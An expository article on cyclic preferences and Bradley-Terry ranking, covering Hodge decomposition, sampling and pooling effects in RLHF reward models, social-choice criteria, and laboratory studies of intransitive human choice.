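When some pairs are never compared, checking triples can miss a cycle. Suppose a researcher compares A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. The four choices can form a cycle, but no three of the options have all been compared with one another. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the cyclic component further, into a "curl" part that shows up in such triangles and a "harmonic" part that appears only around longer loops. If every pair has been compared, the harmonic part is zero.

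"Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory" calls the size of the cyclic component a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. When this component is large but mostly curl, meaning cycles among three items, the paper suggests that the ranking may still hold on a coarse scale. Diners might disagree in circles about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and again about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. We could then trust the ranking of the two groups but not the order within each.

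### The one-eighth law

When all the choices are close to even, the Bradley-Terry fit is approximately the score part of the log odds. Xing proves this and calculates the error from leaving out the cyclic component. The smallest achievable divergence per comparison, in nats, is about one-eighth of the weighted average of the squared cyclic component.

The factor of one-eighth comes partly from the slope of the logistic curve near an even split, where a difference of c in log odds is a difference of about c/4 in probability. The divergence between two nearly even probabilities is about twice the square of their difference, so here it is about 2 · (c/4)² = c²/8.

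For an evenly sampled cycle of three items, the log odds are entirely cyclic, so the law is easy to compare with the exact loss.

| Each item beats the next | Log odds | Exact loss (bits) | One-eighth law (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.119 | 0.129 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.278 | 0.347 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.531 | 0.871 |

The approximation is good for weak cycles but far too high for the 90 per cent cycle. In votes from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, where Xing measured a cyclic share of about 4 per cent, the approximation was within about 10 per cent of the actual loss.

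### How the sampling plan can produce a ranking

If the pairs are sampled unevenly, the fit can return a ranking even though the choices are cyclic. In the same cycle, the log odds are L for A over B, B over C, and C over A. An uneven sample might have 80 per cent of its comparisons between A and B, 10 per cent between B and C, and 10 per cent between C and A.

The weighted cyclic component must cancel at every item, so its size for each pair, multiplied by that pair's share of the comparisons, must be the same all the way round the loop. The sizes are therefore in the ratio 1 : 8 : 8. They must add up to the loop sum, 3L, which makes them 0.18L, 1.41L and 1.41L. Subtracting each from L gives the fitted score differences:

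- A minus B: 0.82L
- B minus C: −0.41L
- C minus A: −0.41L

The fit ranks A first, C second and B last. This order comes entirely from the researcher's decision to ask about A and B more often, since the chooser treats the three items symmetrically. If the researcher had asked about B and C more often instead, the ranking would have been B, A, C, and if the researcher had favored C and A, it would have been C, B, A.

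These figures use the approximation for small log odds. For the 90 per cent cycle, the full maximum-likelihood fit gives differences of 1.56, −0.78 and −0.78, and the same ranking. It predicts that B beats C 31 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 90 per cent.

The uneven plan also makes the model look better. The loss falls from 0.53 bits per comparison to 0.24, because most of the comparisons now involve the one pair that the scores fit well. Held-out accuracy is also inflated if the held-out comparisons follow the same plan. The model predicts the more common choice between A and B, the pair used in 80 per cent of the test comparisons, but gets the other two pairs the wrong way round. Its accuracy is 74 per cent, but would be 37 per cent if the test covered the three pairs equally.

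Such plans are common in practice. Jiang and colleagues describe missing and unevenly distributed comparisons as almost universal in data from e-commerce and the internet. Sampling every pair equally often, or reweighting the pairs to mimic equal sampling, removes this source of spurious rankings. Both methods require data on every pair, which becomes harder to collect as the number of items grows.

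### A wrong order from correct majorities

Even with balanced sampling, where the judge compares each pair equally often, the fitted ranking can disagree with the majorities. In an example from Xing, three answers A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The better answer wins most comparisons in every pair, so there is no preference cycle. But the fitted scores are about 2.67ε for A, 3.33ε for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

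In Xing's attention model, the judge gives ten times as much attention to B against C as to A against C. For instance, she might easily spot a factual error that separates B from C, but need to read carefully to see A's larger advantage over C. The Bradley-Terry model does not include attention, so it accounts for B's decisive wins by assigning B a high value.

With ε = 0.4, A beats B and C 60 per cent of the time each, and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. B's average win rate is 64 per cent and A's is 60, so the Borda order puts B first. The fit does too, giving A a 47 per cent chance of beating B when the actual rate is 60. The loss is only about 0.06 bits per comparison, far less than for the 90 per cent cycle. A fit can therefore have a small average loss and still be wrong about which item is best.

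The order of A and B also depends on C: without C in the study, the fit would put A first, even though A and B themselves hadn't changed. This is a problem for anyone who reads the scores as the values of individual items. But B is the right answer for someone who only wants to know which item wins most often against this set.

A more flexible model would not solve the problem on its own, because the choices do not reveal how much attention the judge paid. Xing proves that if attention can differ from pair to pair, any values that agree with the direction of every majority can explain the data. In this example, such values would put the answers in the right order, but the sizes of the gaps between them would remain unknown. If the judge can also have a separate default tendency for each pair, such as a habit of choosing the first option, any values can explain the choices, so even the order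 is unknown. Separating these explanations takes further evidence, such as response times or an experiment that changes the order of the options.

The approximation breaks down in this example when ε is large. The score part of the log odds ranks B first for every ε, but the exact Bradley-Terry fit does so only while ε is below about 0.63, which corresponds to A beating B 65 per cent of the time. Above that, A has the higher average win rate and ranks first. The rankings differ because the score part averages log odds while the Bradley-Terry fit matches win totals, and a very lopsided result adds much more to an average of log odds than to a win total. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) makes the general point that, with win-loss data, even a balanced design does not guarantee that a Bradley-Terry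 fit recovers the score part.

### Models with a cyclic term

A researcher can estimate the cyclic component, as some neural reward models do, instead of discarding it. Okahara and colleagues fit the log odds as a score difference plus a cyclic term for each pair. So many cyclic patterns are possible that an unrestricted fit would include noise in the cyclic term. They therefore use a horseshoe prior, which pulls most of the term towards zero but leaves patterns that the data strongly support almost unchanged. Because the model is Bayesian, it returns a range of plausible values for every quantity and a probability that the choices satisfy each grade of stochastic transitivity.

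The team tested the method on simulated data with large cyclic components, using 10 items and 20 comparisons per pair. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true log odds 93 per cent of the time. Those from an ordinary Bayesian Bradley-Terry model were less than half as wide and contained the true log odds only 36 per cent of the time. For the score part alone, the ordinary model's intervals contained the true value 92 per cent of the time, so they were a fair guide to the score part but a very poor guide to which item would beat which.

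Okahara and colleagues also analysed 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. Males generally dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. In the fitted model, the cyclic component made up 43 per cent of the squared log odds, and every posterior sample violated weak stochastic transitivity. In one cycle, a female dominated her mate, he dominated a second male, and the second male dominated her. Sex and mating status accounted for 82 per cent of the score component but only 34 per cent of the cyclic component.

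In such cases, the method can leave items unranked, because it places one group above another only if every comparison between the groups is sufficiently certain. At the strictest error level the team used, all ten canaries ended up in a single group. A separate diagram shows the well-supported individual relationships, including the cycles. In a smaller dataset on nine guanacos (relatives of the llama), the probability of weak transitivity was 63 per cent, so it is uncertain whether a full ranking exists.

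Singh and Davidov look for a few three-item cycles that explain the whole cyclic component. Their method first tests which pairs have a cyclic component too large to be noise. It then adds triples containing those pairs until the remaining misfit is consistent with chance. In simulations with 20 items, 30 comparisons per pair and two or three such cycles, the method's squared error was about a tenth of that of a model with scores alone. Estimating every pair separately also gave several times the method's error. These simulations favour the method because they contain few cycles, and real data may contain more.

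They applied it to the 2022–23 English Premier League season, using the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each side's chances. A single score per team did not fit the 380 matches, and the method added cyclic terms for three triples of teams. Combining the estimated cyclic terms with the score differences gives Aston Villa an advantage over Brighton, Brighton over West Ham, and West Ham over Aston Villa. Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United form a similar cycle. The third triple is Leeds, Leicester and Manchester City, but City's score is so high that it remains the favourite against both others, so the cyclic term changes the margins without creating a cycle.

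Each pair of teams met only twice, and Singh and Davidov acknowledge that this makes it hard to identify the right cycles. The lasso, a standard alternative, selected no cycles from the same data. The same cyclic component can have several descriptions, since a cycle among B, C and D is equivalent to a combination of three cycles that each include A. Singh and Davidov choose the shortest description, which assumes that the true structure is simple. Their method is for numerical margins, and they only outline how to extend it to the win-or-lose choices in most preference data.

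## Theory: what pooling over people and wordings does to the fit

Most preference datasets combine answers from several sources. Different annotators label different pairs, and researchers who question language models often average over several wordings. Even if each source is consistent, the combined data can contain a preference cycle.

### Three annotators in a circle

If three annotators rank three chatbot answers ABC, BCA and CAB, pooling their judgements gives Condorcet's cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Scores can reproduce any one of these rankings, but scores fitted to the pooled data predict an even split for every pair. No annotator is actually indifferent between any two answers.

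Pooling can create a cycle even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose three annotators rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and last choices. Their log odds of choosing A over B are 1, −2 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 73, 12 and 73 per cent. The pooled probability is 53 per cent, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. Averaging the log odds would give zero for every pair, so there would be no cycle. Pooling averages the probabilities instead, and because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, one strong preference for B counts for less than two mild preferences for A.

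*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that with only three labelers, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Any such result depends on how varied the rankings are, since three labelers who agree never produce a cycle.

### Hidden context and the Borda order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received, or momentary lapses of judgement. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks items by Borda score if every pair is equally common and each item has its own free score. The argument from win totals still applies because it doesn't depend on where the choice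 probabilities come from. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also connects the Borda order to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The Borda order can differ from what most annotators want. Suppose five annotators compare answers A, B and C, where C is a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse. Three annotators rank them ABC and two rank them BCA. Most annotators rank A first, so A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. But B beats C every time, so B's average win rate is 70 per cent and A's is 60. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, which give A only a 42 per cent chance of beating B.

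Without the paraphrase, A would have come first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this a particular danger with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Its guarantee depends on the similarity measure the developer chooses.

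The Borda rule also rewards annotators for misreporting their preferences. If the three annotators who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40 per cent and C's would rise to 50, leaving A first with 60.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda order with the order of average utility. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it, while the other 20 per cent gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. But four in five users choose other content, so the grant information gets a score 1.39 lower than the other content. The choices would be the same if low-income users gained only 1 unit, though showing the information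 would then lower average utility by 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pairwise choices like these.

An item's Borda score is the average of its percentile positions in each person's ranking, so how strongly people feel has no direct effect on it. This works against the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extreme preferences full weight could also be dangerous. They prove that the two orders agree if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every item. The grant example does not meet this condition, because income affects the value of grant information far more than the value of other content.

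They also tested pooling on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52 per cent of cases. A model trained on the harmlessness half did so in 4 per cent of cases, and one trained on both halves did so in 25 per cent.

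The team then trained models that give each answer a distribution of utilities. One version uses the Thurstonian formula with a separate variance for each answer. The answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but 53 per cent for the combined data. Scoring answers by a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean reduced the jailbreak rate from 31 to 20 per cent. In a version that did not assume normal distributions, the rate fell from 32 to 13 per cent without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

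### When the fit respects majorities

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. One of its standard requirements is that any Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, should rank first. Answer A is the Condorcet winner among the five annotators, but the Bradley-Terry fit does not rank it first. The fit also fails the stronger requirement that it reproduce the majority preferences whenever they form a ranking.

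Xiao and colleagues ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process that trains chatbots on reward-model scores, works well despite these failures. Their answer is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each recorded choice probability is then 0 or 1, so an item's Borda score depends only on how many opponents it beat. A response that beat all the others has the highest possible count. With one label per pair, therefore, the fit puts the Condorcet winner first, and it reproduces the majority ranking if there is one. (As before, an unbeaten response gets a finite score only with a penalty on large scores or an early end to training.)

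The assumption of one label per pair is realistic, but the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and a single label is a poor guide to the majority. Suppose each pair is labelled by one of the five annotators, drawn at random each time. In the recorded labels, A beats both other answers with probability 0.36, B does so with probability 0.40, and the three answers form a cycle with probability 0.24. So A, the majority's favourite, is less likely to come first than B. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels.

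They propose collecting several labels per pair and fitting the scores to the majority verdicts. This produces the Copeland ranking, which orders responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already reduce labels to majority verdicts. The method needs more labels, treats a 51 per cent majority like a unanimous one, and still gives equal scores to responses in a symmetric cycle.

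Picking the right winner may not be enough either, since a chatbot gives a range of answers. Xiao and colleagues argue that the probabilities of those answers should reflect the groups in the population. For the five annotators, the chatbot would give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Converting the original fitted scores into probabilities gives 38 per cent for A, 51 per cent for B and 11 per cent for C, which nobody ranked first.

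All of these results allow each response its own score, but a real reward model computes scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse. In the construction that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines, the two responses differ by a vanishingly small amount, so their comparison has almost no influence on the weights. Other comparisons can then lead the model to rank the two in the wrong order.

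Two papers describe partial remedies. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both unanimity and agreement with a majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated these requirements less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit did on data that included Condorcet cycles.

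### What two-way choices leave unknown

Anonymous two-way choices do not contain enough information for a developer to find the groups of annotators and fit each one separately. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three explanations for a 50–50 split: everyone chooses at random, half the annotators firmly prefer one option and half firmly prefer the other, or everyone considers the options tied and the form forces a choice.

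Asking annotators the same question twice can distinguish a lasting split between people from random choice. Two people disagree half the time whether everyone chooses at random or the population is evenly and firmly split, but one person's two answers disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second. Repeated questions cannot distinguish random choice from forced ties; doing so requires an option to abstain. The method assumes that annotators' first answers don't influence their second, and Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data.

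A third option in each question can also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the annotators have the opposite preferences to the other half. If one type's log odds for a choice are x, the other type's are −x, so the two choice probabilities average to one-half. If each annotator answers only one two-way question, the data look the same as data from an indifferent population, however many annotators there are.

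Now suppose three responses score 2, 0 and −2 for one type and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. Asked for the best of the three, the population picks the first 44 per cent of the time, the second 12 per cent and the third 44 per cent. An indifferent population would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem showing that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of types. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that those features vary widely enough, that an annotator's type is unrelated to the responses she sees, and that extreme types are sufficiently rare.

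Another option is to ask each person more questions. Identifying one person's weights from two-way choices takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are weights. But Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the distribution of types in the population.

In practice, three-way choices helped only modestly. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user choose once among descriptive phrases. They grouped the users by type and trained a language model for each group. For the two opposed personalities, the best model's accuracy was 58 per cent on each with three-way choices, compared with 52 and 55 per cent with two-way choices. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types reached 76 and 77 per cent. For the third personality, two-way choices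 gave slightly higher accuracy, at 65 per cent compared with 63.

Two-way choices also cannot determine the correlations in Thurstone's general law, which describe whether people who value one item highly also tend to value another highly. For example, if all the items have the same mean utility, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that for three or more items with any means, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise probabilities. Best-of-three choices determine both, apart from the arbitrary origin and unit of the scale.

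### Mixing two wordings

A change of wording can split a single chooser's answers in the same way. Suppose a language model picks surgery over radiotherapy 95 per cent of the time when the question gives survival rates, and 15 per cent of the time when it gives the equivalent death rates. With an equal mix of the two wordings, the pooled figure is 55 per cent, and the fit scores surgery only 0.20 higher than radiotherapy. That looks like near indifference, although the model clearly prefers surgery under one wording and radiotherapy under the other. Someone who knew the wording could predict 90 per cent of the answers, compared with 55 per cent from the pooled score alone.

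The score depends on how often the researcher uses each wording.

| Share of questions giving survival rates | Pooled choice of surgery | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | −1.73 |
| 25% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

The preferred treatment changes when the share passes about 44 per cent. With only two items, the fit matches the pooled frequency exactly at every mix, so the quality of the fit does not reveal the problem.

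The same figures could come from an order effect, if surgery won 95 per cent of the time when listed first and 15 per cent when listed second. A Bradley-Terry model with a constant for position would fit both percentages with a score difference of 0.60 and a bonus of 2.34 for the first position. Leaving out the constant would shrink the score difference to 0.20, even though the researcher had shown both orders equally often. Balancing the order prevents position from favouring either item, but the pooled scores still understate the preference.

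Pooling two wordings can produce a cycle among three items. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 under one wording and 0, 2 and 4 under another, and 60 per cent of the questions use the first. In the pooled data, B beats A and C beats B 51 per cent of the time each, while A beats C 54 per cent of the time. The second wording determines the majority for A against B and B against C because its preferences on those pairs are stronger. Both wordings give lopsided answers for A against C, so the more common wording determines the majority there. The scores fitted to the pooled data all lie within 0.06 of one another.

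An equal mix of two wordings cannot produce such a cycle if each follows the Bradley-Terry model, because the pooled majority always favours the item with the higher total score across the two wordings.

The researcher knows which wording was used, unlike an annotator's hidden type, so she can fit each wording separately and report how much the scores differ. If she wants a single utility, she still has to decide how much weight to give each wording. When the source of the variation is unknown, a mixture model can estimate several sets of utilities at once, as researchers have done for language models.

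### Defaults, attention and value

Even one judge answering one wording may report something other than value. In symbols, Xing's model of attention and defaults is

log odds of i over j = η_ij + β_ij · (v_i − v_j)

where v is value on full consideration, β attention and η the default tendency. The model draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which gathering information has a cost. When information about a pair costs more, the judge responds less to the difference in value, while any initial leaning remains.

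A default attached to the items, like the taste for concise answers described earlier, goes straight into the fitted scores. If b_i is item i's bonus and attention is the same for every pair, the scores are

r_i = β · v_i + b_i

Suppose answers A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0, and C's familiar format adds 1.5 to its score. When attention is 1, the scores are 2, 1 and 1.5, which puts C above B. When attention falls to one-half, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and C, the worst answer, ranks first. The fit is perfect in both cases, so no test of fit or held-out accuracy on similar data would reveal the error.

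Uneven attention, by contrast, usually breaks the loop condition, and differences between annotators are one cause. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of one step of difference on the log odds, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70.

Suppose two judges, one from each end of this range, agree that A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. If both judge every pair equally often, the pooled log odds around the loop sum to about 0.70, but the fit still ranks the items correctly. If the more sensitive judge sees only B against C and the other judge sees the remaining pairs, B's average win rate slightly exceeds A's, and the fit ranks B first. The ranking can therefore depend on which judge sees which pairs.

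The equation also cannot be solved for value. Log odds of 1 for A over B could reflect a value difference of 1 with attention of 1, or a difference of 10 with attention of 0.1. They could also reflect a value difference of −1 with attention of 1 and a default of 2, in which case B is better. As the previous section noted, some set of defaults can reconcile any values with the choices. More data of the same kind, a larger reward model or a prior over rewards therefore cannot settle which explanation is right without further assumptions. The scores can summarise the choices well without measuring value.

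Even without defaults, weak attention increases the number of labels needed to find out which of two items is better. That number grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. Weak attention also makes an even split ambiguous, because the items could be equally good or one could have a serious flaw that nobody noticed.

Response times help somewhat to tell these cases apart. In the experiment with the bars, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and its average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. These were judgements of angle with a known right answer, and Xing cautions that they differ from the preference judgements used to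 train chatbots.

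## Laboratory experiments: are people's preferences cyclic or only noisy?

Pooling data from consistent sources can create a cycle, so a cycle in pooled data is weak evidence about any one person. Psychologists have therefore asked individuals the same questions many times, mixing in other questions so that people do not repeat remembered answers. Some of these people choose in cycles, but researchers still disagree about whether their preferences are cyclic or only noisy.

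### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cyclic preferences. He started from a rule that an employer might use to choose between two job candidates. She picks the one with the higher IQ, but if the gap is 3 points or less, she picks the more experienced one, because test scores are imprecise. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. She picks the first over the second and the second over the third, but she picks the third over the first because their IQs differ by 6 points. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

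Tversky designed five gambles to trigger cyclic preferences. Gamble a offered a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by one twenty-fourth and cut the prize by 25 cents, down to gamble e, an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. The cards gave the prize in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing a with e.

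Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers in a preliminary session fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between the options in every pair 20 times. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, and his statistical test rejected it for five. One participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent, d over e 85 per cent, and e over a 85 per cent.

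A Bradley-Terry fit would hide almost all of this. Each gamble won between 46 and 54 per cent of this participant's comparisons, so the fitted scores would lie within about 0.25 of one another, and the highest predicted choice probability would be about 56 per cent.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky estimated how large a gap in ability each of 15 selected students needed before it affected their choice, and wrote new applicant profiles around that threshold. About 31 per cent of the triples were cyclic, compared with 20 per cent expected under weak stochastic transitivity and 30 per cent under the semiorder. None of the students realised that their choices were intransitive. One participant in the first experiment described his rule accurately, but when asked whether it could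 lead to intransitivity, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky traced the cycles to the way people compare options. Someone who evaluates each option separately and picks the one with the higher total will always be transitive. Someone who compares the options one attribute at a time may not be. In his additive difference model, x is preferred to y when

Σ φ_i( u_i(x) − u_i(y) ) > 0

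where u_i is the value of attribute i and φ_i converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. If every φ_i is proportional to the difference, the sum is just one total minus another, and each option has a utility. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes this is the only transitive case. If even one φ_i shrinks small differences or exaggerates large ones, some set of options will produce a cycle.

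Tversky did not think such choices were necessarily irrational, since comparing by attribute saves effort and usually gives a good approximation. His gambles exploited the cases where the approximation fails, and the effect depended on how far apart the chances and prizes were. Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, six when the chances were further apart and eight when the prizes were closer together. The experiments therefore test whether reliable cycles can occur, as he intended, but do not estimate how common they are.

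### One person as an electorate

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even Tversky's participants may have had transitive preferences throughout. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day. Her rankings of the places on those days are Condorcet's ABC, BCA and CAB, so her choices over a term form his two-to-one cycle. The same team's earlier paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual preferences.

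Regenwetter and colleagues instead test whether some mixture of rankings could have produced the choices, which for five items means testing the triangle inequalities. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies that broke at least one inequality, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant, and another's was borderline (p = 0.05). Tversky's own test wrongly used the standard chi-squared distribution, which does not apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of the region a model allows. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of rankings.

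They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening, using updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. This gave 54 sets of choices, three from each student. Eighteen sets broke at least one triangle inequality, but only two did so significantly, both from the same student. That is no more than chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported Tversky's result but later research cast doubt on it. *Risky decision making*, published in 2016, reports that few individuals in recent replications fitted the semiorder.

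However, the mixture test can miss long cycles. Any one ranking can satisfy at most four of the five preferences in a five-item cycle, so a mixture of rankings allows someone to follow each step up to 80 per cent of the time. The participant described above averaged 82 per cent, which is too close to that limit to be significant with 20 answers per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test detects about 77 per cent of violations, but they drew these violations at random from all the patterns that break the inequalities, so the figure does not measure the test's power against someone who follows a cycle with moderate consistency.

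Someone whose preferences are transitive can also fail the test. Suppose she always ranks x above y above z, but picks the wrong option 5 per cent of the time when x meets y or y meets z, and 25 per cent of the time when x meets z. Her probabilities of picking x over y, y over z and z over x are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which sum to 2.15, above the limit of 2. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out another assumption, that the person draws a new ranking at random for every choice. If her ranking instead lasts for a whole session, her answers violate the statistical test's assumption of independence.

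The brain-damage study by Yu and colleagues provides some evidence of real violations, because four of its 20 healthy volunteers failed the mixture test when choosing between gambles, where chance would produce about one failure. The people with ventromedial damage all passed the test, but one of the ten people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe failed it with gambles. The healthy volunteers passed every test with artworks, and all but one passed with chocolate. Cycles may therefore be more common among options that differ on a few visible attributes, although errors that vary from pair to pair could also explain the failures.

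### An index and a model applied to the same people

In 2010, Kalenscher and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people while they chose between five gambles like Tversky's, facing each pair 20 times. They scored each person on an index of intransitivity and classified anyone above 0.3 as intransitive. In a commentary on that study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reclassified the same people by comparing statistical models. Two models were transitive (a mixture of rankings and a single ranking with errors), two used semiorders, and one placed no restrictions on the choice probabilities.

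| Verdict from the models | Index above 0.3 | Index of 0.3 or below |
|---|---|---|
| A model that allows cycles | 6 | 1 |
| A transitive model | 3 | 11 |
| Undecided | 9 | 0 |

The index classified 18 people as intransitive, but the models confirmed that classification for only six. The two methods could also rank people in opposite orders. Participant 5 barely passed the index's threshold, but the models gave very strong evidence against both forms of transitivity. Participant 24 had a much higher index, but a mixture of rankings fitted well.

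An index that counts cycles can mislead because the count depends on where an inconsistency falls. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks 102 objects perfectly except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two objects are two places apart and 100 if they are at opposite ends of the ranking.

For two of the nine undecided people, the reported figures are strong evidence against both transitive models, though they do not clearly favour a semiorder. The same two models also fail for six of the seven people already classified as allowing cycles. The seventh fitted a semiorder best but also fitted a mixture of rankings well. In total, eight people made choices that contradict both forms of transitivity, fewer than half of the 18 whom the index identified.

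### What response times add

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to answer faster and make fewer errors when they have a strong preference, so mistakes should tend to be slow. If every choice in a cycle is consistently fast, noise is a less plausible explanation.

Their formal test compares the two answers to the same question. Let F_x(t) be the share of x choices made within time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. The data reveal a preference for x over y if

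P(x over y) · F_x(t) ≥ P(y over x) · F_y(t)

for every t. In other words, whatever deadline the researcher sets, the person has chosen x before it at least as often as y.

The proof assumes that the person has a momentary strength of preference, positive for x and negative for y, and that a stronger preference always produces a faster answer. Answers before a given deadline are then those with a strength above some level s in either direction. If the inequality holds for every deadline, then for every s, a strength above s is at least as likely in favour of x as in favour of y. Adding up these differences in probability over all values of s shows that the average strength favours x or is zero. This average is the person's preference by definition, so the conclusion holds for any noise that averages zero.

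They applied the test to Kalenscher's data and to a 2015 experiment in which 60 people each made 960 choices between gambles. They examined loops of options, including loops of more than three options. For an average participant in the 2015 data, the test revealed every preference in 21 per cent of the loops, and 19 per cent of those fully revealed loops were cyclic. In Kalenscher's data, the figures were 54 and 14 per cent.

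Of the apparent cycles, meaning the violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the test classified 19 per cent as real in the 2015 data and 40 per cent in Kalenscher's. The rest could be noise or real cycles, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. They conclude that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain the cycles they identified.

That conclusion depends on response times varying with the size of the utility difference. Suppose the academic who picks the nearest meeting place takes equally long whichever place she chooses. At every deadline, she picks A over B twice as often as B over A, and she favors B over C and C over A by the same ratio. The test would classify her preferences as cyclic, although she has a transitive ranking every day. If her speed depended on utility differences, the average differences around the loop would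 sum to zero, so they could not all be positive and the test could not find a cycle.

Sampling error is another difficulty, because the theorem concerns exact probabilities and Kalenscher's participants answered each question only 20 times. In one cycle that counted as real under the test, a participant chose the preferred option 65, 90 and 60 per cent of the time. Someone with no preference would choose a given option at least 12 times out of 20, or 60 per cent, about one time in four. If both papers number participants the same way, Brown and colleagues classified this same participant as transitive.

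### Preference reversals and cycles in single choices

Some of the best-known evidence for cycles comes from people who choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Whenever they chose the safer gamble, 127 of the 173 participants asked for more money to give up the riskier one. These preference reversals persisted in later experiments, even when people had a financial incentive to rank the gambles consistently.

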